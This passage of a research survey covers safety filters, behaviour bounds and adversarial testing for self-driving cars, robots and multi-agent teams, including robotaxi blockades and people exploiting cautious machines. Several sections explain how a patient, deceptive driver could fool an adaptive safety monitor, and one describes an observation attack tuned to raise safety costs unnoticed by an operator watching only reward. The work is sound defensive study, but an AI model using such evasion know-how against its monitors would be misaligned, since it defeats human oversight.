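The researchers tested the method on pairs of people who swapped lanes in a driving simulator. When a faster car came from behind and overtook, the network gave it the larger weight, which matches the slower drivers' habit of yielding. The method failed when the two cars started side by side at the same speed. Sometimes one driver yielded and sometimes the other, so the network assigned equal shares everywhere. A car that relied on those shares would plan for the other driver to make half of the correction,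 even though that driver might make none of it.

Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, learn a probability distribution over drivers' shares of responsibility, so that a scene can have two likely outcomes. They trained their model on five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection and tested how well it predicted the next second of driving. Five versions of the model missed by more than a metre in 9% to 10% of cases. A similar network that predicted the drivers' actions directly, without modelling responsibility, missed by that much in 1.3%. Most cars in the recordings moved at a constant speed, and two of the five versions gave every driver the same share in every scene.

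A distribution covers disagreements among ordinary drivers, but not a driver who knows the custom and exploits it. If slower cars nearly always let faster ones in, someone in a slower car can wait until the self-driving car starts to move across and then speed up to close the gap. Neither study gives a safety guarantee against such a driver. So far they aim to describe how people share the effort, and they leave controlling a car to later work.

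### Narrowing the bound for predictable drivers

A learned custom treats all drivers in the same position alike. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, instead adjust the bound to the particular person nearby. Their safety monitor starts from a model in which the human is either a leader, who plans on the robot giving way, or a follower, who accommodates the robot. The model gives a sequence of actions a probability proportional to

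exp(β × reward)

The reward is the human's own and covers things like speed, comfort and avoiding a crash. β measures how closely the person follows the model. When β is high, the person almost always takes the best option, and when it is near zero, every option is about equally likely.

At each moment the monitor does the following:

1. It compares the person's recent driving with the model and updates the probabilities of each role and of three values of β: 0.1, 1 and 20.
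2. It predicts what the person may do over the next two seconds and drops every sequence of actions with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It takes the hardest braking, acceleration and turning among the remaining sequences as the new behaviour bound.
4. It looks up the backward reachable tube for that bound and overrides the planner if the car reaches the tube's edge.

A simplified example shows how quickly the bound can change. A driver can either yield, for a reward of 1, or push in, for a reward of 0, and the three values of β start out equally likely. The predicted chance of pushing in is about 25%. Each time the driver yields, the higher values of β become more likely. After the driver has yielded 18 times, the predicted chance of pushing in falls below 0.1%, and the monitor stops guarding against it. If the driver then pushes in once, β = 20 becomes almost impossible and the predicted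 chance of pushing in again jumps to 27%.

Tian and colleagues compared this monitor with one that always uses the full worst case. They simulated 20 interactions for each type of driver in each of two settings. The table gives the share of time steps in which the monitor overrode the planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, adaptive | Motorway, worst case | Motorway, adaptive |
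|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 9.2% |
| Follows it roughly | 29.8% | 7.3% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. As intended, the adaptive monitor became almost as cautious as the worst-case one with the distracted driver. When the researchers removed β, so that the monitor always relied on its model, a quarter of the roundabout interactions with the distracted driver ended in a crash. In a replay of 200 recorded encounters between real cars, the adaptive monitor flagged far fewer as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, although the real drivers still took more risks than the adaptive monitor would have allowed.

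The distracted driver never reacts to the self-driving car, which reveals the problem from the start. A deceptive driver would yield 18 times, wait for the car to come close, and then push in. The monitor would widen the bound at once, but the car may already be inside the new, larger tube, just as a follower may already be too close when its leader brakes harder than assumed. The lack of collisions in these tests is therefore good evidence of safety around careless drivers, but little evidence of safety around patient, malicious ones.

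### Hostile for a few seconds, then cooperative

Driving instructors teach people to allow for others who are briefly distracted. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, turn this advice into a game. The self-driving car plans 15 seconds ahead and imagines that every other road user is hostile for the first few seconds and cooperative afterwards. The imagined cost to another road user i is

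Jᵢ = ∫ from 0 to T_adv of g_adv dt + ∫ from T_adv to T of g_coop dt

T is the full 15 seconds and T_adv is the length of the hostile phase. The hostile cost g_adv grows with the distance to the self-driving car, so the other driver steers towards it. The cooperative cost g_coop penalises coming too close. Both costs also include ordinary driving goals, such as staying near the middle of the lane. A solver searches for a local Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no road user can do better by slightly changing their own plan.

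In one simulation, a car approaches from the opposite direction on a two-lane road. With T_adv at zero, the self-driving car barely leaves the middle of its lane, because its plan relies on the other driver to swerve. With T_adv at five seconds, it moves outward to make room. In another simulation, at an intersection with a pedestrian and a car turning left, setting T_adv to one second is enough to make the self-driving car swerve right. The solver computed each plan in less than 0.75 seconds, and it can handle more than two road users, which is difficult for the standard grid method.

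These simulations show what the car plans when it is planning for a hostile driver. They don't test the plans against one, so they give no collision rate. The modeled driver is also milder than the worst case, since its objective includes its own lane and speed as well as causing trouble.

The choice of T_adv, the assumed length of the hostile phase, is a weak point. Chiu and colleagues suggest, for example, using the longest hostile phase that changes the normal plan only slightly. T_adv then depends on how much inconvenience the designers will accept, when it should depend on how long real drivers stay dangerous. The assumption doesn't cover a driver who stays hostile for longer. Frequent replanning helps because every new plan begins with a fresh hostile phase, but each plan still assumes that the hostility will end after T_adv. A plan can therefore lead the car into a place that is safe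 only if the other driver calms down in time.

Chiu and colleagues leave to future work the reverse order, in which others cooperate first and turn hostile later. They mention a car approaching a junction where someone may be about to run a red light. A driver who earns trust and then abuses it follows the same order.

### Planning for deception

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses that problem directly, using the example of a self-driving car that meets a person in the road and doesn't know whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, a self-balancing scooter. A pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, while a Segway rider can move at up to 8 m/s, but only one way. The car keeps a **belief**, a probability for each type of person, and updates it as the person moves.

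Earlier methods use the current belief to choose a behaviour bound and then calculate as if the belief would never change. Hu and colleagues make the belief part of the state. A state now records the positions and speeds of the car and the person together with the probabilities, and the game runs over all of these. If Dᵢ is the set of actions open to a person of type i and b(i) is the probability of that type, the behaviour bound is

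D(b) = all actions in any Dᵢ with b(i) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the designers choose. The calculation assumes that the person's next action always comes from D(b). Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. It means that a person can't suddenly do something that only a nearly ruled-out type could do.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and the person has walked so steadily that the probability of a Segway has fallen to 0.02. A planner that treats this belief as fixed ignores the Segway's higher speed and may drive close by. But the person can still move in ways that are possible on foot but look slightly more like riding. After enough of these movements, the probability passes 0.05, the higher speed returns to the bound, and the person can race into the car's path. The Deception Game calculates how soon the person could bring the higher speed back into the bound and how far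 the car would have travelled by then, and it counts a state as safe only if the car could still escape. The car can therefore benefit from a person's good behaviour and still escape if that behaviour changes.

The car can also act to find out whether a person is walking or riding. In one simulated encounter, the person switched between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a rider for more than four seconds so that the car couldn't tell which they were. The car turned left, and the person responded with a move that only a pedestrian could make. The car could then turn right and pass in front of the person, because a pedestrian was too slow to get back in its way.

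Hu and colleagues compared their method, the Deception Game, with three other planners. The first guards only against the most likely type of person. The second, a "contingency" planner, guards against every type except those below the threshold. The third, a robust planner, always guards against every type. On a version of the problem small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly, the Deception Game had no failures in 1,000 trials and took 4.7 seconds on average. The robust planner also had no failures but took 6.3 seconds. The planner that guarded only against the most likely type was slightly faster than both but failed in 11% of trials.

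A larger version also included nine possible destinations for the person. It was too big to solve exactly, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate a solution. A failure here means a collision or the car leaving the road. The figures in brackets also count trials that the car didn't finish within ten seconds.

| The person | Most likely type | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
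|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, obeys the inference hypothesis | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Deceptive, free to break the hypothesis | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Heads for a destination, with some randomness | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

The Deception Game is the best choice when the inference hypothesis holds. When the person may break it, its failure rate rises from 5.7% to 36.4%, and the robust planner is much safer, although it hardly ever finishes the task. Even the robust planner failed in 22.3% of trials against the first opponent, because a trained network only approximates the worst-case answer. With this approximation, neither planner keeps its formal guarantee.

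The main protection against someone who breaks the hypothesis is a lower threshold. In the small version of the problem, Hu and colleagues also tested a person who used types with probabilities as low as 0.05, with the car's threshold set at 0.2. The Deception Game then failed in 3.3% of trials, about as often as the contingency planner. A threshold of 0.05 would have put that person back inside the bound, but would probably have made the car drive more slowly. At a threshold of zero, the method becomes the robust planner.

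Another protection is to never rule out a type permanently. In one simulation, the car began with a 92% belief that the person would not cross the road, and the person later violated the hypothesis as well. The Deception Game car revised its belief in time and passed safely. The contingency planner had permanently discarded the other destinations, and it hit the person. This was a single trial, so the 36.4% in the table is a better guide to what happens when the hypothesis fails.

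An adversary can also attack the belief itself. For a scene from real traffic, Hu and colleagues replaced the simple belief with a neural network's predictions and trained an adversarial driver against the car. To intercept the car, the adversary made small deviations from its predicted path that greatly shifted the network's predictions. With a planner that only recalculated after each new prediction, the car collided with the adversary. The Deception Game avoided a collision because its training had included such shifts. These experiments used only one intersection.

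### Practising against learned attackers

Engineers can also skip the formal analysis and train a planner against simulated drivers who try to make it crash. If the attackers may do anything, many training runs end in crashes that no driver could have avoided, as with the surrounded car, and the planner learns little from them. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) keeps only attacks in which a crash can be avoided, and adjusts which ones the planner practises on as training proceeds. The planner reached the target performance in 59% of the training steps that unrestricted adversarial training needed, and its final crash rate was 26% lower.

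Blame also matters in testing, because engineers learn more about a planner from a crash if the planner was at fault. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains attackers to produce failures for which responsibility is clear. When attackers trained against one planner faced two others without retraining, the attribution rate stayed at 86% or higher, and almost all of the scenarios were physically feasible. The attribution rate was lower at roundabouts, where interactions are harder to judge.

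In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) build attackers from the planner's own traffic model, a network trained on driving logs to predict how nearby cars move. They add a switch that sets which cars attack. For each scene, the system picks one attacker and adds a second if it predicts that the pair will do more damage. It measures each attacker's contribution by comparing the scene with a replay in which that car drives normally. The researchers then freeze the attackers and train the planner against them, with a penalty for driving worse than before in normal traffic.

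The researchers modified an existing planner, Plan-R1, and scored both versions out of 100. The score rose from 77.5 to 80.1 on hard scenes from real driving, and from 34.9 to 40.7 on InterPlan-LongTail, a benchmark of rare and difficult interactions. Ordinary driving didn't get worse. When the researchers removed the terms that protect normal driving, the planner did slightly better on the hard scenes, but it became a little over-cautious in ordinary traffic, where its score fell from 90.7 to 88.6.

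The gains are modest. When learned attackers controlled the surrounding traffic in the hard scenes, the original planner lost 4.2 points and the retrained one lost 3.1. PDM-Closed, an older planner built from hand-written rules, scored 45.9 on InterPlan-LongTail, higher than either of them, but did much worse on the hard scenes from real driving.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee and doesn't cover every scenario. The training also limits the behaviour it covers, by allowing at most two attackers and checking that their driving stays realistic. The attackers build their movements from patterns in ordinary driving logs, which probably include very few people blocking a robotaxi on purpose.

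## Robots and robotaxis that people block on purpose

In autumn 2026 a man in Denver began trapping robotaxis and throwing eggs at them. The cars belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which had opened its Denver service in September. According to the police account quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he stopped his car in front of a Waymo and set traffic cones around the robotaxi so that it couldn't leave. He then threw the eggs and drove off. Waymo counted at least 30 attacks, and a company investigator reported seven of them to the police.

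Denver's prosecutors declined to file charges because they saw no damage and therefore no crime, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*. They kept collecting evidence, though, and planned to ask the city attorney how to make the man stop. In early December, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo disagreed about the damage. The company had taken cars out of service and spent up to $2,000 on cleaning, or about $67 an attack.

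The public doesn't know how the cars' software decides what to do about a cone. Tangermann writes that Waymo programmed the cars to treat cones as no-go zones but gives no source, and Waymo may have trained some or all of the response on examples. Either way, the response would rest on a similar assumption about the people who put out cones. They are nearly always road crews with a reason to close a lane, so avoiding every cone works well until someone else buys cones and uses them to block a car. A human driver could get out and move them. Cones can also cause trouble without an attacker, as in August, when a Waymo got stuck among cones and lane closures on Denver's Colfax Avenue, according to the local newspaper Westword.

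The trick predates the Denver service: in July 2023 the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a cone on the bonnet disables a robotaxi (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles each week, by Stumpf's figure, and such attacks are still rare by comparison, so a behaviour bound fitted to that driving would probably not cover them.

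### Safety without liveness

A car that stops for a man with a traffic cone has obeyed its collision-avoidance rule, but it has also stopped working as a taxi. Computer scientists separate **safety**, which means that something bad never happens, from **liveness**, which means that something good eventually does. In the notation used for the safe set, a car has both if a single policy p satisfies two conditions:

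safety: ∀h ∈ H(D) ∀t ≥ 0, xₜ ∉ F

liveness: ∀h ∈ H(D) ∃t ≥ 0, xₜ ∈ Goal

Goal is the set of states in which the task is done, for example with the passenger at the right address. At city speeds, stopping usually meets the first condition, even under a wide behaviour bound D. No policy meets the second condition if D includes people who will stand in front of the car for as long as they like. Similarly, the robust planner in the Deception Game experiments seldom finished in time against a deceptive person.

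A collision proves that safety has failed, but no single moment proves that liveness has failed, because a blocked car might still arrive later. Engineers can make this failure detectable by setting a deadline. For example, if a car must never stand still for more than two minutes while someone attacks it and a passenger is inside, then exceeding that limit is a failure, like a collision, and belongs in the failure set F.

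Late one night in May 2026, two vandals in San Francisco attacked a stopped Waymo with a passenger in the front seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that for about ten minutes, while the attackers shattered the windscreen, the passenger could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. He feared for his life. This is his own account, and Waymo has refused to give him the video that could confirm it. If it is accurate, the car protected the attackers by standing still but left the passenger in danger. A failure set that contains only collisions would leave out this incident.

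Stopped cars can also harm people who have nothing to do with them. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, complained to the state that robotaxis had stopped in traffic lanes after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 and blocked key streets. He said they stopped because they had trouble with growing crowds and traffic. He wanted Waymo to prove in advance that it can keep people moving, which is a liveness requirement.

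If F includes such failures, the backward reachable tube contains every place where somebody could box the car in, which is most city streets. A filter that kept the car out of all of them would leave it almost nowhere to drive. Designers can reduce the danger with less restrictive measures, such as leaving room to pull out from behind a stopped vehicle, or giving passengers a horn and a remote operator who can move the car. None of these measures is guaranteed to work against a determined group.

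### The robot in the shopping mall

Researchers had the same problem with a much slower machine about ten years earlier. A Japanese team that included Dražen Brščić and Takayuki Kanda sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone stood in its way, the robot politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went the other way. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that children, mostly in groups with no adult nearby, blocked the robot on purpose. Some went on to kick, punch and shake it, one called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

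The researchers built a statistical model of when abuse happens. It estimates the probability of abuse from three things:

- how long the robot has been interacting with someone;
- how many pedestrians are around;
- whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres.

The researchers combined the model with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. When the estimated risk was high, the robot turned towards a more crowded area or a taller person, who was more likely to be an adult. In the real mall, this reduced abuse.

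The escape rule doesn't help the robot withstand abuse, but moves it to a place where people are likely to behave better because an adult will probably step in. This suits a robot that can do its job anywhere in a mall, but a robotaxi has to go where its passenger is. The rule also reduces liveness, since a robot that avoids groups of children can't serve the well-behaved ones. Finally, it assumes that tall people will protect the robot, so a robot using it in Denver might have driven up to the man with the eggs.

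The team also asked the children why they did it. Of those they interviewed, 74% described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like, and half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Making robots more lifelike may therefore not protect them, at least from children.

### The crosswalk game

Most people who hold up a self-driving car are probably trying to cross the road. Adam Millard-Ball, a planning researcher, argues that cautious cars will encourage them. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* presents his argument as a game of chicken, in which two players head for the same spot and each hopes the other will give way. A pedestrian can walk or wait, and a driver can yield or drive on.

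Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) assign illustrative payoffs to a game of this kind in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*. Each cell below lists the car's payoff first and the pedestrian's second.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Car drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

Losing time counts as −1, saving time counts as +1, and a crash is far worse for both, especially for the pedestrian. Either cars drive on and pedestrians wait, or cars yield and pedestrians walk. Both habits are stable because neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Local custom determines which habit a street has, which is why visitors to Rome hesitate at kerbs where residents stroll across.

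Let q be the probability that the car yields. Walking is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1,000) on average, and waiting is worth −1, so it pays to walk if

q > 999/1,001 ≈ 99.8%

This pedestrian stays on the kerb if a human driver fails to stop even once in 400 times. With a car that always stops, q is 1 and the pedestrian should always walk. The car then gets a payoff of −1 every time, although it avoids every crash.

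Millard-Ball sees three ways this could turn out. Pedestrians may take over city centres, with cars dropping people at the edge. Governments may respond with fences and fines. Or people may keep driving their own cars, because self-driving cars are too slow when pedestrians keep stepping in front of them.

### Do people take advantage of cautious machines?

Şahin and colleagues tested the prediction with 36 people in virtual reality. The participants had to deliver pizza across a busy street, and a fast delivery sometimes earned an extra point. A gap of about three seconds separated two waves of traffic, and the next vehicle was either automated or driven by a human. The researchers had told participants that automated vehicles always stop and that human drivers may not. The estimated chance of crossing in front of the vehicle was 26% with a human driver and 73% with an automated vehicle.

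Participants could also signal to a driver, who agreed to stop half the time. The difference between automated vehicles and drivers disappeared when the researchers counted only drivers who had agreed to stop, at 71% against 72%. They conclude that people respond to the risk and don't care whether a machine is driving. The comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because it leaves out more than a third of the trials, including all those in which someone took a chance with a human driver. The participants were also young and found the virtual street unrealistic. The researchers told them how the cars behave, so the experiment shows what people do once they are sure that a car will stop, but not how many will become sure.

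Other experiments suggest that people's willingness to cooperate can depend on whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans, but repaid the agents' cooperation less often and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The work covered nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people, according to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021).

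One of the games, the Trust game, separates greed from caution. Participants played for points worth real money. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Because the first player has already cooperated, the second has nothing to fear, so a selfish choice is exploitation.

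Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier work. The artificial partner cooperated as often as human players had in the same role. In the second game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each does better, or at least no worse, by being selfish, whatever the other does. The table shows how many people cooperated.

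| Role | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The American second players were less than half as likely to repay an AI partner as a human one. The researchers had predicted some exploitation in Japan as well, but the 10-point difference there was too small to distinguish from chance. Because only some of the participants reached this decision, the result doesn't rule out exploitation in Japan. There is better evidence that the effect is smaller in Japan than in the United States. People who had exploited an AI partner also reported more guilt in Japan, with an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

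These results seem to conflict with the jaywalking study, where people treated human drivers and machines alike once the risk was the same. One possible reason is that stepping in front of a driver who has already agreed to stop only delays the driver a few seconds, while the selfish choice in the Trust game takes 70 points from someone who has just been generous. Guilt may therefore restrain people more in the Trust game, so not feeling it toward a machine would change their behavior more there. If that is right, people will treat cautious cars worse than cautious drivers mainly when the other party loses a lot. The Osaka case is a reason not to rely on national averages here, because the children lived in Japan and abused a robot that many of them thought could suffer.

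### What happened on a real street

Participants in laboratory games have a reason to be selfish and are told what the machine will do. In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, Hulse (2022) looked for the same boldness outside the laboratory. The study included a survey of 267 people about imagined encounters and observations of 330 real ones with driverless shuttle pods, in a part of London where vehicles and pedestrians share the space. The people surveyed did not think pedestrians were less vulnerable around driverless vehicles. Some pedestrians were bold at first when crossing, but this faded, and pedestrians usually gave way when they and a pod passed each other. Hulse saw signs of uncertainty and discomfort, and no sign that people were taking undue risks.

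This is the best evidence here against the idea that everyone will soon walk in front of driverless cars. It is weaker evidence of what people will do once the cars are familiar, and Hulse limits the good news for safety to the short term. London pedestrians had probably met few such pods, whereas the pizza deliverers knew exactly what to expect.

The study also can't rule out rare attackers. Even if none of 330 randomly chosen encounters had involved deliberate blocking, the true rate could still be close to 1%. In a city where robotaxis meet thousands of people a day, that would mean dozens of blockades a day, and the Denver case shows that one person can carry out 30. Hulse's pedestrians are a good sample for predicting how a car will fare on an average street, but not on nights when people set out to block it.

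### Punishment, assertive driving and the law

Hulse points out that a car that always gives way would be impractical because its journeys would take too long for the people who need it most.

One proposal is to make exploitation unprofitable. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people play an online game in which their car and a self-driving car met at a one-lane bridge. The car that started nearer had the right of way. In each of 20 rounds, players earned 13 cents, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. A player could "bully" the self-driving car by driving onto the bridge out of turn, because the car would back off to avoid a crash.

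For a control group of 18, the car simply put up with this. For the other 37 players, it retaliated in the next round, following a policy p that solves

maximise V_car(p, h*) subject to V_human(p, h*) ≤ θ

Here V is a player's reward, h* is the human's best response to p, and θ is a cap on what the human can earn. The car maximizes its own reward while keeping the human's earnings at or below the cap. With θ at 2 cents, it drove onto the bridge and blocked it for 18 seconds, sounding its horn. In a simplified version of the game, going first is worth about 12 cents to the human and going second about 10. Bullying therefore gained a player about 2 cents and cost at least 8 in the next round.

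About 15% of players in each group never bullied. Among those who did, all 16 in the control group did it again. Retaliation clearly reduced this, but 17 of the 31 players who faced it still bullied again. The researchers can't fully separate the effect of the punishment from that of the horn, but players mostly credited the punishment in their comments.

On a real road, the car would have to meet the same driver again and recognise them, and a car that crawls across a bridge also delays everyone behind it. A more basic problem is that the threat works only on people who want to get somewhere. The man in Denver wanted the car to stand still, so blocking the road for longer would have given him more of what he wanted.

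A second response is to make the cars drive more assertively. Jurgis Karpus, the lead researcher on the exploitation experiments, asks whether a self-driving car that nobody lets in should become less polite. In the crosswalk game with the payoffs above, a car could keep pedestrians on the kerb by failing to stop about once in 500 times. No company could defend that policy, because each failure would injure or kill somebody who had stepped out.

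A milder version, which Şahin and colleagues mention with approval, replaces the rare crash with something frequent and slightly unpleasant, such as the car edging into the pedestrian's space. Suppose a fright is a loss of 10 for the pedestrian, compared with 1,000 for a crash. The car would then have to frighten pedestrians in more than 18% of encounters to make waiting worthwhile for them. Edging forward probably works on people in a hurry, but if the car always brakes in the end, people who cross the same road every day will learn that it is a bluff. It also reduces the distance that keeps pedestrians safe if they stumble, and it has no effect on someone who has already put cones around the car.

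Legal penalties can deter people from stepping in front of a car without making the car more dangerous. In the crosswalk game, walking beats waiting by 2 points when the car always stops, so an expected penalty of more than 2 points is enough to deter pedestrians. If the police catch one offender in a hundred, the fine has to be equivalent to more than 200 points. In the jaywalking experiment, the chance of crossing was 38% when the participant was alone and 16% when a police officer stood nearby, even though the officer stepped in only half the time and the worst penalty was a lost delivery. The chance rose to 74% when another pedestrian walked out first and stopped the traffic. Exploitation may therefore spread by example, and early enforcement may be more effective than late enforcement.

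So far prosecutors have concentrated on damage. In August 2025 San Francisco charged a man over several attacks on Waymo cars, with three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 in damage and one count of causing less than that with prior convictions, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025). A blockade made of cones damages nothing, so a law against damage gives its victims little help. An offence of obstructing a driverless vehicle would fit the Denver case better. The police would still have to find the man. In early December they hadn't identified him, although they had photographs and video of him and had traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo.

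## Teams of trained agents when one member is taken over

A robotaxi mostly meets strangers, but many machines work with teammates that the same engineers trained. In **multi-agent reinforcement learning**, several agents, such as a fleet of drones, learn together by trial and error. They act at the same time, and in the cooperative version they share a reward. Each agent learns its own policy, which usually depends only on what that agent can observe.

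Agents trained together come to depend on each other's corrections. Suppose one drone always moves aside when another cuts across its path. The second drone never collides, so it keeps cutting across. The limits on each agent's behaviour, which training left implicit, then consist of little more than its teammates' habits.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. An agent trained with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with a copy, but only 4.6 with a partner that moved around the kitchen counterclockwise instead of clockwise, because each expected the other to get out of the way. A teammate under an attacker's control can do more damage than this partner, which was competent and had merely learned a different habit.

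### Sharing the avoidance or doing it alone

The safety filter that Choi and colleagues designed for drones and air taxis has a version for each assumption about the neighbour. Let B be the closest that two agents will come if both avoid each other as well as they can, minus the separation they must keep. The pair can stay safe as long as B is zero or more. Let p be the action that an agent's trained policy proposes, and a the action it takes after filtering. In the cooperative version, agents i and j both solve the same problem:

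minimise |aᵢ − pᵢ|² + |aⱼ − pⱼ|² subject to Ḃ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + γB ≥ 0

Ḃ is the rate at which B changes, and γ is a positive constant. The smaller B is, the more slowly it may fall, as with the control barrier function for cars. Both agents get the same answer, and each carries out its own part.

In the non-cooperative version, agent i changes only its own action and has to satisfy the rule whatever the neighbour does:

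minimise |aᵢ − pᵢ|² subject to Ḃ_worst(aᵢ, aⱼ) + γB_worst ≥ 0 for every possible aⱼ

B_worst comes from the max-min value function, in which the neighbour does its worst.

In a made-up example, an agent uses the cooperative version with a hijacked neighbour. B is 200 m, γ is 0.05 per second, and the proposed actions would make B fall at 30 m/s. The rule allows only 10 m/s, so the pair needs a correction of 20 m/s. If both agents have equal influence, the filter assigns 10 m/s to each. The hijacked neighbour ignores its part, so B falls at 20 m/s. Each time the honest agent solves the problem again, it still leaves half of the correction to the neighbour. If the proposed actions would continue to lower B at 30 m/s, B reaches zero after about 11.5 seconds. After that, the two can't keep their separation even if the neighbour starts to help, although the honest agent might have managed the whole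 correction alone at the start.

The non-cooperative version avoids this but needs more room. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet (670 m) apart, Choi and colleagues calculate that a neighbour making worst-case manoeuvres can threaten that separation from up to 4,600 feet (1.4 km) away.

### Three air taxis that all cooperate

In the running example from Choi and colleagues, an air taxi flies at 110 knots. It can't hover or fly slower than 60 knots, and its tightest turn at this speed has a radius of about 570 m. A second taxi is approaching at the same speed from about 1.3 km away, and the pair is close to the edge of its cooperative safe set. Both taxis run the cooperative filter and reach their goals safely.

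The researchers then add a third taxi, about 1.4 km from the first. Every pair is still inside its own safe set, and all three taxis try to avoid collisions, but they come closer than the rules allow because avoiding one neighbour can conflict with avoiding another. Control theorists use the term **leaky corner** for a state where every pair could stay safe on its own but the group can't. Finding these states exactly means analysing all the agents together, which quickly takes too much computation.

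Choi and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid this conflict if at most one neighbour is close enough to threaten it in the worst case. The agent and that neighbour share responsibility for avoiding each other, while all other agents keep away. The proof covers only that one agent's own conflicts, so two of its neighbours may still conflict with each other. It also assumes that the other agents keep away, which a hijacked taxi may not do.

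To make such crowding rarer, the researchers penalise agents during training when more than one neighbour is within this range and approaching. They tested this in simulations where all the taxis cooperated. With eight taxis merging into one corridor near San Francisco, taxis were too close in 0.021% of the recorded data, compared with 0.055% for a policy trained without any safety measures, and the average journey took 451 seconds instead of 676. With sixteen taxis on two crossing routes, journeys were again much shorter, but taxis were too close almost as often as under the policy without safety measures (0.056% against 0.058%).

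The filter from Lederer and colleagues uses the worst-case check when it can, which gives some protection against a hijacked member. If even one agent finds an action that passes the check, the safety condition holds for the whole group at that step, whatever the others do. In a simulation of two agents pulling a load on springs, the check mostly failed when an agent came close to its limit. The group then depends on the cooperative fallback, which does not protect it from a hijacked member.

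### Tampering with what a few agents see

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams that had learned to earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. Their attacker adds small errors to the observations of a few randomly chosen agents instead of controlling them directly. Those agents still follow their usual policies, but on false information. The other agents, which the researchers call benign, receive correct observations.

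The attacker knows the agents' policies and the full state of the environment. Few real attackers would know this much, but the assumption is reasonable for finding out how bad an attack could be. The attacker tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward, so that an operator who watches only the reward won't notice the attack.

The benign agents can push back. Let C(m, u) be the team's expected safety cost, where m stands for the actions of the compromised agents and u for those of the benign ones. Suppose the team is exactly at its limit when the attack changes m by a small amount Δm, which raises the cost. If the benign agents now choose the most rewarding actions that keep the team within its limit, their own change Δu satisfies

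∇ᵤC · Δu ≈ −∇ₘC · Δm

The left side is the effect of the benign agents' change on the cost, and the right side is the effect of the compromised agents' change with its sign reversed, so the effects of the two changes cancel out. Zhu and colleagues call this response **cooperative resistance**. For example, if a compromised car creeps into a junction, the other cars slow down just enough to offset the added risk.

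Resistance can also keep the attack from showing in the team's reward record. The total doesn't fall if the compromised agents gain at least as much reward as the benign agents give up.

In the main test, six agents controlled two simulated robot hands that turned objects over. The team incurred a cost whenever one particular finger moved outside a set range. Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained with four different methods. The table shows the reward and the average cost per episode under the version of their attack that targets the cost directly.

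| Training method | Cost, no attack | One agent compromised | Two | Three | Reward, no attack | Reward, three compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |
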